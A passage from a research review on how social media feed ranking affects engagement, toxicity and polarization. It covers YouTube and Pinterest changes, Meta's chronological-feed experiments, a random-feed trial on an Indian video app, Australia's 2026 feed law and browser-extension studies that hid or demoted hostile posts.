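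All of the viewing also took place after 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues show that YouTube's recommendations weren't generally pushing heavy viewers toward more extreme videos by then, but they can't show that YouTube's changes caused the moderation they found. They sampled 125 people and deliberately included many far-right viewers, because far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the total. Cutting recommendations further might do little for far-right viewers if they would look for the videos anyway, but it could matter more for someone who has never seen one.

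Less is public about YouTube's practice in 2025 and 2026. Moehring and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that YouTube surveyed viewers about their overall experience on the site. YouTube's 2026 letter to Ofcom described the limits on repetition for teenagers but gave no measurement of their effect. An undated explainer from YouTube still cites the 70% drop from 2019. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a 2026 paper on radicalisation, describes the algorithm's role as contested and reports some evidence that it has steered people towards mainstream media since the changes.

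### Pinterest

Pinterest asks users about qualities such as "inspiration" and "personal relevance". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, it uses the answers to evaluate new ranking models before launch and to diagnose problems. Surveys used this way can improve a feed without being part of the ranking score, because a model that raises clicks but leaves users reporting less inspiration may never be launched. The institute says most platforms survey users to gauge general sentiment and often don't use the answers to steer the feed.

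Pinterest also lets users state which body types, hair patterns or skin tones they want to see first, according to company comments quoted by Social Media Today. The outlet warned that a shift to stated preferences would probably reduce short-term metrics, which many listed companies would struggle to accept.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a test in which Pinterest changed the ranking of related Pins to favour those that people were likely to save and come back to. The ranking still relies on predicted behaviour, but returning to a Pin takes more intent than a passing click. The test ran for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. Clicks on saved Pins during return visits rose by about 1%, and the number of people making them rose by slightly more. Sessions of at least five minutes rose by 0.41% per user, but the number of users who had any such session didn't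 change detectably. The new ranking therefore seems to have increased use among people who were already committed, but the test didn't show that it kept people who would have left.

The best-known argument that this approach is profitable rests on Pinterest's overall business results. Chief executive Bill Ready said he would put users' long-term well-being ahead of short-term engagement, and turned off social features for under-16s. Fortune's *Decision that tanked Pinterest stock price helped make it Gen Z winner* (2025) reports that the share price fell 26%, but that Generation Z later made up more than 40% of users. Pinterest changed in many other ways in those two years, and turning off social features isn't a ranking change. Its case shows that a company can prosper after such a decision, but not that the decision caused the success.

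### What people inside the companies report

Cunningham and colleagues give the broadest account of industry experience in a 2025 paper in the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*. Many participants in their workshop had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality. They said the relationship was strongest for political and health posts, and for posts that spread through long chains of reshares. Penalizing low quality should therefore reduce short-run engagement most in the areas where misinformation does the most damage. Where quality and engagement aren't opposed, a platform can promote quality with little or no loss of engagement.

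Participants generally believed that many quality signals raise long-term retention, but few public experiments support this belief. The main ones are YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos and Facebook's two-year test without clickbait penalties, and both concern material that people click on and then regret. They are much weaker evidence that demoting political insults, which some people enjoy, would also raise retention.

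The public evidence for surveys is even weaker. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used models that predict survey answers, and several said that at least one of these models was correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such correlation, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Meta has since reported that its interest survey improved retention, but the announcement includes no figure for the gain.

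A correlation also can't establish that better-rated posts make people stay. Loyal users may simply give higher ratings.

Ten people wrote the preprint, two of them at Pinterest and two at LinkedIn, and the Integrity Institute's *Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* presents the project as a collaboration with Pinterest. Companies benefit if people believe they can fix their feeds profitably without new laws. But their staff have seen hundreds of experiments that outsiders haven't, and the paper openly states what it lacks. Its conclusions are best read as informed testimony, because readers can't check the private results or learn which ones the participants left out.

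Later publications aren't fully independent confirmation either, because Leif Sigerson of Pinterest and Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley, helped write this paper as well as *Better Feeds* and the 2026 workshop paper on long-term experiments.

### The Better Feeds proposals

Because so much of the evidence is private, Moehring and colleagues propose that governments require platforms to produce public evidence. Most importantly, platforms would have to run continuous holdouts of 12 months or longer, with published results and an independent audit. They would also have to disclose the data and weights their rankings use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Each platform would have to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. A platform that knew too little about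 what benefits minors would have to give them a feed without personalisation.

Long holdouts would reveal gains that fade. At Pinterest, badges (the small alert counts on an app's icon) at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but Sigerson and colleagues report that the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says most platforms don't run holdouts for longer than a business quarter.

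The most obvious objection is that holdouts are a burden, mainly for small companies. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 6,300 people. A service with 50,000 users would have to keep an eighth of them on an outdated design for a year, while one with 100 million would need less than 0.01% of them. Engineers also have to maintain the old version, and people in the holdout miss any real improvements. Exempting small services would remove most of this burden.

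A published result would be hard to interpret. A general holdout measures the combined effect of everything a platform launches in a year, and platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues. A regulator could learn that a year of changes had left users less satisfied, but not which change to reverse. A harmful ranking change could also go unnoticed if the company had improved something else.

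Companies could also game the measures. One participant in the 2026 workshop gave the example of a team that knows people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. More people are then active after seven days, but that no longer reliably predicts whether they will be active after 60. A year-long holdout makes this harder, though a company that chose its own measure of long-term value could still choose one it was sure to improve. Publishing the weights might also help spammers, but secrecy offers only limited protection, since Polish party workers and BuzzFeed's editors adapted to Facebook's weights without seeing them.

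The proposals leave open who decides what counts as quality or long-term value. Moehring and colleagues define long-term value as outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences, and acknowledge that the people affected by a ranking don't always agree on which values it should promote. Surveys let users give their views, but the company writes the questions. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. An auditor could confirm that Facebook had counted those answers correctly without learning whether users would have chosen that question.

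## Feeds without personalisation on Facebook, Instagram and an Indian video app

Platforms can use surveys and quality ratings to add terms to a feed's scoring formula. A blunter change is to stop predicting what each person will respond to. Meta tried this in 2020 by giving some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. In 2023 an Indian app went further and showed two million people posts chosen more or less at random. These experiments show how much harmful material personalisation adds and how much people use a feed without it.

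### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States and randomly moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months, starting in late September 2020. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023.

People spent less time on both apps when the feed was chronological. The volunteers were unusually heavy users, and those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Those on the chronological feed spent 37% more than average, or about 21% less time than the ranked group. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84% more than average, so the chronological group spent about 11% less time.

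On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half, but it raised political content by about 15% and content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Political and untrustworthy content also rose on Instagram, though by less. A likely reason is that a chronological feed drops both ranking weights and penalties, so insults gain no advantage from the comments they attract and unreliable pages appear as often as they post.

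None of this detectably changed people's political attitudes, including affective polarization. But the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that switching ranking off may not undo effects it has already had.

Two companion experiments on Facebook, each with about 23,000 participants, made narrower changes. One removed all reshared posts for three months. Participants saw less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but also learned less about current events. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which reduced the uncivil language participants saw. Neither experiment measurably changed attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a paper about X's algorithm, cites the result on like-minded sources alongside a different field experiment in which news exposure on social media did affect affective polarization.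 The null results therefore don't rule out that changing a feed can affect how people feel about the other party.

### Which ranked feed was the comparison?

Facebook changed its ranking while the election study was running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected that the company's temporary emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed, which was the control condition.

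This could exaggerate how much worse the chronological feed was. In an invented example, 4% of posts in the chronological feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with 3.2% in the usual ranked feed and 2.4% in the emergency version. Switching to the chronological feed would raise the share by 67% during the emergency but by 25% at other times.

The random assignment still makes the comparison valid for those three months. Guess and colleagues had also cautioned that an election period was unusual. But readers can't conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, or that it has no effect on their attitudes. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, Facebook reduced misinformation within weeks by tuning its algorithm, while keeping a ranked feed.

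### Giving everyone a chronological feed

Meta changed the feeds of only a small share of its users, so the public debate around them didn't change. Changing everyone's feed might have collective effects that such an experiment can't detect.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates replacing Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, using data from Italy for 2018 to 2022. The model estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, then whether the user retweets them. In the simulation, the chronological feed modestly reduced retweets, and people spread their retweets over more sources. Audiences also became less segregated in every simulated month, meaning that sources in different camps shared more of their followers.

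They then searched for a setting that would also increase engagement. The one they found increased diversity and reduced segregation, but only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did. In this model, then, most of the improvement in diversity and segregation isn't possible without reducing engagement.

The simulation is weak evidence about harm, because people who retweet a wider range of sources could be reading more widely or spreading more kinds of misinformation. The model also keeps the posts fixed, so politicians and newspapers don't post more often, which would be the obvious way to get attention in a chronological feed. It also assumes that people never retweet a source they hadn't retweeted the month before, which leaves out most discovery of new accounts.

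### Random posts for two million people

A chronological feed still reflects its user's tastes, because the user chose the accounts in it. For a cleaner test of removing personalisation, the economist Aarushi Kalra worked with an Indian app that she calls TipTop. The app resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. They mostly look at a feed of images, videos and text from people they don't follow, and they often forward posts to friends on WhatsApp. Greetings and devotional posts are especially popular.

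*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment in which TipTop randomly assigned 2 million users to a feed without personalisation and 6 million to a control group that kept the personalised one. TipTop represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers. For the 2 million, its engineers replaced that list every day with random numbers close to the average. Users had agreed to experiments in the terms of service but didn't know about this one, so the experiment avoids the bias that comes from studying volunteers.

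The main results cover 231,814 active users of the Hindi-language version in the first month (10 February to 10 March 2023). Kalra counted a post as toxic if Perspective, a Google classifier, scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. She was mainly interested in attacks on India's Muslim minority, but the classifier also flags other kinds of abuse.

| Average per user in one month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
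|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| All posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Hours on the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| All posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |

The estimate for time is much less precise than the one for posts viewed. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 52%. Most people kept using the app but used it less. The share who left altogether rose from 3.0% to 3.6%, and logins fell by 6%.

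TipTop charges advertisers 0.55 rupees per thousand views. At that price, Kalra estimates that the drop in use from extending the random feed to everyone would have cost the app about 4 million rupees, or less than $50,000, in the first month. The same drop would cost far more on an app with American advertising prices.

### A cleaner feed or just less of it

Roughly half of the 27% fall in toxic posts can be explained by people viewing fewer posts overall. Toxic posts made up 18.8 of 247 views with the personalised feed (7.6%) and 13.8 of 211 with the random one (6.5%). If people had viewed 14% fewer posts with no change in the mix, they would have seen about 2.7 fewer toxic posts, compared with the actual reduction of 5.

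The averages also combine opposite effects. Kalra divided users into five groups by how toxic their feeds had been before the experiment. In this table, the number before each arrow is for the personalised feed and the number after it is for the random one.

| Toxicity of earlier feed | Toxic posts viewed | All posts viewed | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 → 12.9 | 227 → 228 | 4.2% → 5.7% |
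| Second fifth | 15.0 → 15.8 | 272 → 257 | 5.5% → 6.1% |
| Middle fifth | 21.2 → 16.2 | 305 → 252 | 7.0% → 6.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 28.0 → 18.8 | 325 → 279 | 8.6% → 6.7% |
| Highest fifth | 37.6 → 19.0 | 329 → 252 | 11.4% → 7.5% |

The groups average more posts than the whole sample, so the rows are better for comparing groups than for reconstructing the total. The heaviest viewers of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, and slightly more than half of that reduction came from toxic posts making up a smaller share of what they saw. The lightest viewers saw 35% more, because the personalised algorithm had learned that they didn't want such posts and had shown them fewer.

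The random feed therefore reduced overall harm if harm rises in proportion to the number of toxic posts people see. But it made things worse for people who had been avoiding abuse, perhaps because they were its targets, and their exposure may matter more.

The result also depends on the score above which Kalra counts a post as toxic. With a cut-off of 0.3, the toxic share of views fell only from 3.0% to about 2.9%. With a cut-off of 0.4, it rose slightly from about 0.3%. The random feed therefore didn't reduce the share of views going to the posts that Perspective scored as most toxic, and any reduction in the number people saw must have come from people using the app less. The classifier is imperfect, and such posts are rare, but they are presumably the ones that worry regulators most.

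The experiment also did not completely isolate the effect of personalisation. The average post in the random feed had about 101,000 views across the app, compared with 242,000 in the personalised feed. People with the random feed therefore lost widely popular posts as well as posts suited to them, and losing the popular posts may explain some of the fall in use. A feed that showed everyone the app's most popular posts might have kept more users, though it could also have been more toxic.

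### What people did with the posts they saw

Users with the random feed shared 35% fewer posts but only 20% fewer toxic ones. They became much less likely to share an ordinary post, but the rate at which they shared the toxic posts they saw rose by 18% on Kalra's measure, which averages over users.

She interprets this as people seeking out what they already liked. They did use the search box more, but searches accounted for only 0.004% of shared posts, so searching can't explain much. A simpler possibility is that some people like to send a friend one inflammatory post a week, and will find one whether the feed shows them five or three.

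The lightest viewers saw 35% more toxic posts over a month but didn't share more of them. This fits Kalra's broader estimate that people's tastes affect what they share far more than exposure does. In her model, a 1% cut in the toxic share of what people see reduces the toxic share of what they pass on by only 0.16%.

Attitudes apparently didn't change either. Kalra surveyed 8,387 users, mostly by telephone and after the experiment, about topics such as redistributing wealth and affirmative action. The two groups gave similar answers, and she could rule out differences of 5 percentage points or more. The survey could still have missed an effect of the size that ranking changes usually have. If half of a group agrees with a statement, an effect of 0.05 SD changes that share by about 2.5 points.

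People with the most toxic earlier feeds reported spending more time on other platforms, although this result was borderline significant (p = 0.06). If they did spend more time there, TipTop's figures overstate the benefit. The fifth of users with the most toxic earlier feeds viewed 76 fewer posts a month. If they viewed 76 posts on another app instead, and 11.4% of those were toxic as before, they would have seen about nine toxic posts there, cancelling nearly half of their reduction of 19 toxic posts.

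### Making only part of the feed random

TipTop wanted to appear politically neutral, so it wouldn't test a feed aimed at people who like toxic posts. Kalra instead used her model to simulate one, mixing personalised and average recommendations in different proportions for people with above-average interest in toxic posts.

Under the model's assumptions, people view fewer posts when the toxic share of their feed differs from the share they prefer. The loss grows with the square of the difference, measured on a logarithmic scale, so small differences reduce views only slightly. If a person prefers a feed that is 12% toxic on an app where the average is 8%, a fully random feed lowers their toxic share to 8%. A feed that is 60% random lowers it to 9.6%, which is 60% of the reduction, with about 30% of the loss in views.

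In Kalra's simulation, a feed that was 60% random reduced toxic sharing mainly by changing what people saw. When 80% or more of the feed was random, much of the reduction came from people using the app less. She concludes that a regulator could choose a mixture that lowers toxic sharing without driving many users away.

That conclusion depends heavily on the formula, which fits the results of her experiment poorly. The middle fifth should have lost almost no interest in the random feed, since its toxic share was close to what they were used to, but they viewed 17% fewer posts. The lowest fifth should have been put off by the extra toxic posts but viewed as many posts as before. Kalra suggests that this group comes for greetings, which are hard to find elsewhere. People evidently care about much more in a feed than its toxicity, and even a partly random feed would take some of that away. Mixing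 would therefore probably reduce engagement more than the model implies.

Removing personalisation would also be an oddly indirect way to reduce toxic posts. In the experiment, each person saw five fewer toxic posts out of 247 posts in total, or 2%. TipTop could in principle have matched that by demoting toxic posts directly, replacing those five and leaving the other 242 alone. It would have needed a classifier that people trusted and a willingness to defend what the classifier flagged.

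### Instagram's 50% and the Australian law

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists at a briefing on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when users switch off recommendations, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*).

The 50% figure is a company's claim from a press event, and "as much as" makes it an upper limit. It is several times the 11% fall in time spent that the 2020 experiment implies for Instagram. Both figures could be right, because engagement includes likes and shares, which can fall further than time spent, and because Instagram now relies much more on recommended videos from strangers than it did in 2020, so removing them takes more out of the feed. The 50% figure would be stronger evidence if it came from a randomized test, since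 people who choose a chronological feed may already be trying to cut down.

Mosseri's explanation was that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". For example, someone who follows 50 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day will get about seven posts a day from friends and 50 from brands. On X, too, news organizations supplied a much larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one. This is a problem with ordering posts purely by time, and Instagram could address it without predicting what anyone will like, either by limiting how many posts each account contributes or by offering a feed of friends only.

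Instagram's chief also warned that creators would find it harder to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). Measures of viewers' satisfaction wouldn't capture this drawback for creators.

The claims came two days after Australia's government published a draft law for consultation. The plan would require platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed includes personalised recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Pearlman (2026) wrote in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred a rule keeping recommendations off unless the user asked for them.

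Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026, after the government reached a deal with the Greens. So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* that platforms must let users turn the algorithm off and that penalties can reach 5% of global revenue. The September draft had capped penalties at A$109 million, so the new maximum is higher for any company with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. The law is also meant to let people sue platforms whose design has harmed them.

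Australians can't yet choose their default feed. The government has announced a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). Once the rules apply, users will be able to have an app always open to posts from accounts they follow. Some platforms already offer such a feed but make users select it again on each visit.

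### Is less time a loss or a gain?

Kalra treats the fall in use on TipTop as a sign that people value personalisation. Users could have kept scrolling through random posts but chose to do something else. On this reading, the drop in time spent roughly measures the benefit they lost, and a law that leads people to switch off recommendations makes their feeds less useful.

Constantin interprets Mosseri's figures the opposite way. He points out that Australian legislators regard time on the platform as part of the harm, so Mosseri was describing the bill's intended effect. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, also suggests that less scrolling might be a net gain for society even though it costs the platforms money.

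Time alone can't settle this, but looking at what people stopped viewing helps a little. Among TipTop's heaviest viewers of toxic posts, these made up about a quarter of the reduction in views, and the rest were posts the classifier labelled harmless. Anyone who counts only toxic posts as harm should see most of the reduction as a loss. Someone worried about lost sleep would count the other posts too, and might welcome the whole reduction.

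Mosseri's claim about satisfaction matters more than the 50%, because satisfaction is better evidence. A large fall in satisfaction would be a loss to users if it lasted, although Constantin argues that Mosseri was describing a loss of engagement and not a harm to users. People who have just lost a familiar feed may be annoyed for a few weeks and then adjust, or unfollow the brands that post too much, so the fall might not last. Kalra's published results cover only the first month of an experiment that ran until the end of the year, so they don't show whether use recovered or kept falling.

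Platforms could test this during Australia's transition by sending the new notification to a random half of users a few months before the other half. Researchers could then compare the groups' satisfaction, sleep and time spent across all apps. The average difference would be smaller than the effect on people who switch, because many people will ignore the notification. If it led 10% of users to switch, and switching improved their sleep by 0.2 SD, the average improvement across the group would be only 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each group, which is too many for most academic studies but a tiny share of Instagram's users in Australia.

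## Hiding or moving down hostile posts: two browser-extension experiments

On TipTop, the fall in toxic posts was a side effect of removing personalisation. Two research teams have instead targeted hostile posts directly and left the rest of the feed in the platform's order. Neither team needed a platform's permission, because both changed the feed in the user's browser.

### How an extension changes a feed

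A browser extension is an add-on program that can read and alter a web page, as ad blockers do. When a site sends a batch of posts, the extension copies their text to the researchers' server, where a classifier scores each one. The extension then hides or moves high-scoring posts.

The two extensions changed the feed at different points. One edited the page after it had loaded, hiding toxic posts and moving the next post up to fill the gap. This took about 0.4 seconds for a typical post on Twitter, and sites load posts before the reader scrolls to them, so most people never saw a post disappear. The other extension intercepted X's reply to the browser, usually 35 posts including five advertisements, and reordered the posts before passing them on. This added about three seconds when a user first opened the feed, including for the control group.

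Using a browser extension lets researchers choose what to test. Meta's 2020 election experiments covered only changes the company had approved in advance, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. *Platform independent experiments on social media* (2025), a commentary in *Science*, adds that later changes to a platform can invalidate earlier findings. An outside team can run its test again, though it may have to rewrite its code whenever the site changes its pages. Other researchers have since run a six-month test of five rankings, described in Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

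### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 desktop users in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements that did not mention toxicity. After two weeks of recording, a browser extension began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 users, and hid nothing for the other 351.

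The classifier, Detoxify, estimates what share of human raters would call a text toxic. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, or three raters in ten. This removed 6.6% of the content and lowered the average toxicity score of what people saw by 73%. After accounting for time spent in phone apps, the extension hid about 4.4% of everything these people would have seen on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

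The table gives the daily changes relative to the average. Those in brackets are not significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2% | (−1.5%) | −6.8% |
| Advertisements shown | −27% | (−5.7%) | not measured |
| Opening a post's comments | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Likes, posts and reposts | (−10%) | (+4%) | (+36%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | (−46%) |

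The number of ads in people's Facebook feeds fell much more than the time they spent on the site, because Facebook places ads between posts and people scrolled through 25% fewer posts. The counts of ads and posts include those the extension hid, so the hiding itself didn't produce the fall. The researchers estimated that Facebook and Twitter together lost $440 in revenue over the whole experiment, at 2022 prices.

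People spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day across the three platforms, but 1.8 more on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one company hides toxic posts, it may therefore lose visits to companies that don't, and its users may see some of the same abuse there.

The fall in the toxicity of people's own writing suggests that abuse spreads from reader to writer, though part of the fall may be simply because people can't answer insults they haven't seen. A much larger study, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. It found that filtering didn't change how much people joined in, how much offensive content they wrote or how often they visited. Nextdoor may have less abuse to filter than Twitter did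 in 2022, but the conflicting results are a reason not to count on filtering to make users politer.

The evidence for a drop in engagement is also weaker than it appears in the table. An index of nine measures fell by 0.054 SD, which was highly significant by the team's main method. A more common method groups each person's days together, because a person's behavior tends to be similar from one day to the next. The fall is significant only at the 10% level by that method, although the result for Facebook alone is still significant at 5%. The researchers also chose this index after registering a narrower one, which fell by 0.032 SD.

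### What users lose when the abuse goes

A drop in use needn't mean a worse feed, because people can be curious about hostile posts and still wish they hadn't seen them. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. They also found suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts in future than to read neutral ones. But participants found a profane post more entertaining than a clean version and didn't ask for extra pay to read it.

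The browser experiment found no significant effect on well-being, or on how much people would pay to keep the extension for another month. Only about half the participants answered that survey, so it could detect only large effects.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up designed to measure mental health, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*. In a six-week experiment with 664 desktop users, they hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Some of the control group had random posts hidden at the same rate, and their symptoms didn't change, so the disruption to the feed alone didn't cause this.

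The researchers think the extension cut people off from what their friends were arguing about. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The extension had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, where feeds are built around topics.

The 95% confidence interval for symptoms runs from about 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Even the low end is as large as the usual effect of ranking changes on well-being, so the finding needs replication before any platform acts on it. Still, it undermines the assumption that hiding abuse cannot harm the reader. The team suggests that platforms could label toxic posts and let people decide whether to open them, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers.

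### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues chose a narrower target and didn't hide anything. Their study, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), appeared in *Science*. It concerns posts that express at least four of these eight attitudes:

- dislike of people who support the other party
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in opponents' areas
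- support for violence against the other side
- support for candidates who ignore democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A small classifier picked out the political posts, and the language model GPT-3.5 then answered yes or no for each attitude. Before the experiment, posts that met the definition made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

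The team recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and around the time Joe Biden left the presidential race. The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes during the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test of moving hostile posts down and 529 were in a test of moving them up. Each test had its own control group.

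To move a post down, the server multiplied its position by the number of attitudes it expressed and then by ten. For example, a post in third place that expressed five attitudes dropped about 150 places. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so for most of them a demoted post effectively disappeared. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. In the other test, the server added hostile posts from the feeds of participants with the same politics, and exposure rose by 23%.

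The day after the experiment, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down raised the rating by 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and moving them up lowered it by 2.5 points (0.2 to 4.8). If ratings have an SD of 20 points, these changes are a little over 0.1 SD, which is large for a week's change in ranking. The researchers compare the effect to about three years of growth in American partisan hostility. The comparison is fair only for size, because nobody has measured whether the effect outlasted the experiment.

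Participants also rated their emotions in short surveys inside the feed, again on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down reduced reported anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7, while moving them up increased anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Calm and excitement didn't change detectably. In the survey after the experiment, none of the emotional effects was significant, so they probably faded quickly.

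In tests on Facebook, Instagram and X, switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, probably because the switch changes many things at once and removes fewer of the hostile posts.

### "Not significant" is not "no change"

The 2024 preprint of the X study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reported no significant change in any engagement measure and concluded that any effect would be small. The table shows its figures for the test that moved hostile posts down. The last column gives the range of changes compatible with the data, as a percentage of the control group's figure, after adjusting for people's earlier behaviour.

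| Measure | Control group | Hostile posts moved down | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | −8% to +3% |
| Minutes per day | 46.8 | 42.2 | not given (P = 0.10) |
| Share of viewed posts reposted | 0.74% | 0.46% | −27% to +14% |
| Share of viewed posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | −20% to +8% |

All these intervals include both zero and losses large enough to alarm a company. Facebook, for example, weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts to avoid losing visits. An experiment that can't rule out an 8% fall in visits would have been too imprecise to guide that decision.

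The results for time spent are the hardest to compare. The treated group spent 9.8% less time on X than the control group, a slightly larger drop than the 9.2% on Facebook that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported as a drawback. Only the Facebook drop counts as an effect, mostly because the X estimate is more uncertain. The toxicity study's own estimate for time on Twitter is close to zero, but the interval runs from −10% to +7%, so time there could have fallen as much as it did on Facebook.

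The final version of the X study used eight measures: visits, time, posts viewed, posts viewed for at least a second, likes, reposts, and the shares of viewed posts that people liked and reposted. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people whose feeds had hostile posts moved down spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. The preprint's estimates for these rates had tended in the opposite direction, which suggests that the data can't show whether the rates rise or fall. Because people spent less time on X and liked fewer posts, which The Decoder also reports, "no cost" is hard to defend as a summary.

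A drop in time spent on X still wouldn't prove that people missed the hostile posts. In the preprint, people who had hostile posts moved up also spent 7% less time on X than their control group. Both drops could be chance, or any change to X's own order might reduce use.

Settling the matter would take far more people. If the standard deviation of time spent equals its average, detecting a 1% change takes about 157,000 people per group, although adjusting for earlier habits would lower that number. Of the studies described here, only the Nextdoor trials come close to that size.

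### Why one study found a cost

Whether posts were hidden or moved down probably explains little of the difference between the two experiments, since posts that dropped 150 places were nearly as invisible as hidden ones. It matters more which parts of the site each extension changed. The toxicity study's extension hid comments as well as posts, and when it hid a toxic reply on Twitter, it also removed the rest of that thread. On Twitter, people looked at 13% less material in comment sections but no less in the feed. The X experiment changed only the feed, so people could still read any argument in the comments under the remaining posts.

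The two definitions also select posts that differ in how much engagement they attract. Toxic posts made people click, while hostile political posts on X attracted slightly fewer likes and reposts per view than other political posts. Replacing hostile political posts with milder ones should therefore reduce a platform's engagement less than hiding toxic posts would.

The two experiments define a visit differently. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues counted a new visit after three minutes of inactivity or a switch to another platform, and found that visits to Twitter fell by about a quarter. Piccardi and colleagues counted a new visit only after a gap of an hour. Someone who checks on a quarrel once instead of every ten minutes makes fewer visits by the first definition but the same number by the second.

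The X experiment's design also kept engagement up. Researchers paid participants $20 to finish, told them to use X every day, emailed them each evening and dropped those who hardly opened the feed. Participants in the toxicity study only had to leave the extension running for a chance at a gift card. That study lasted six weeks, while the X experiment lasted one, so participants' use had more time to decline and the researchers got more days of data per person.

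### Classifier errors, political bias and phones

Detoxify's makers acknowledge that it gives too much weight to swearing and does worse on text unlike the Wikipedia comments it was trained on. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer that they were testing the tools platforms actually have, and that the model can catch abuse without swear words, such as a claim that women are less clever than men. That is a good defence of the experiment, but it weakens the general conclusion that platforms must choose between less toxicity and more engagement. If people find profane posts entertaining, some engagement may have been lost because jokes were hidden, and a better classifier could avoid that loss.

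Political bias is a more serious objection to the X study. The instructions for the eighth attitude covered posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance, as much ordinary argument does. A post needed four of the eight attitudes to qualify, and four of them tend to appear together: dislike of the other party, distrust, unwillingness to have contact and rejection of inconvenient facts. A bitter partisan post could therefore qualify without supporting violence or anything undemocratic.

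The definition also covered a larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds (34%) than in Democrats' (29%). The difference may reflect the content of the posts or how GPT-3.5 classified them, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

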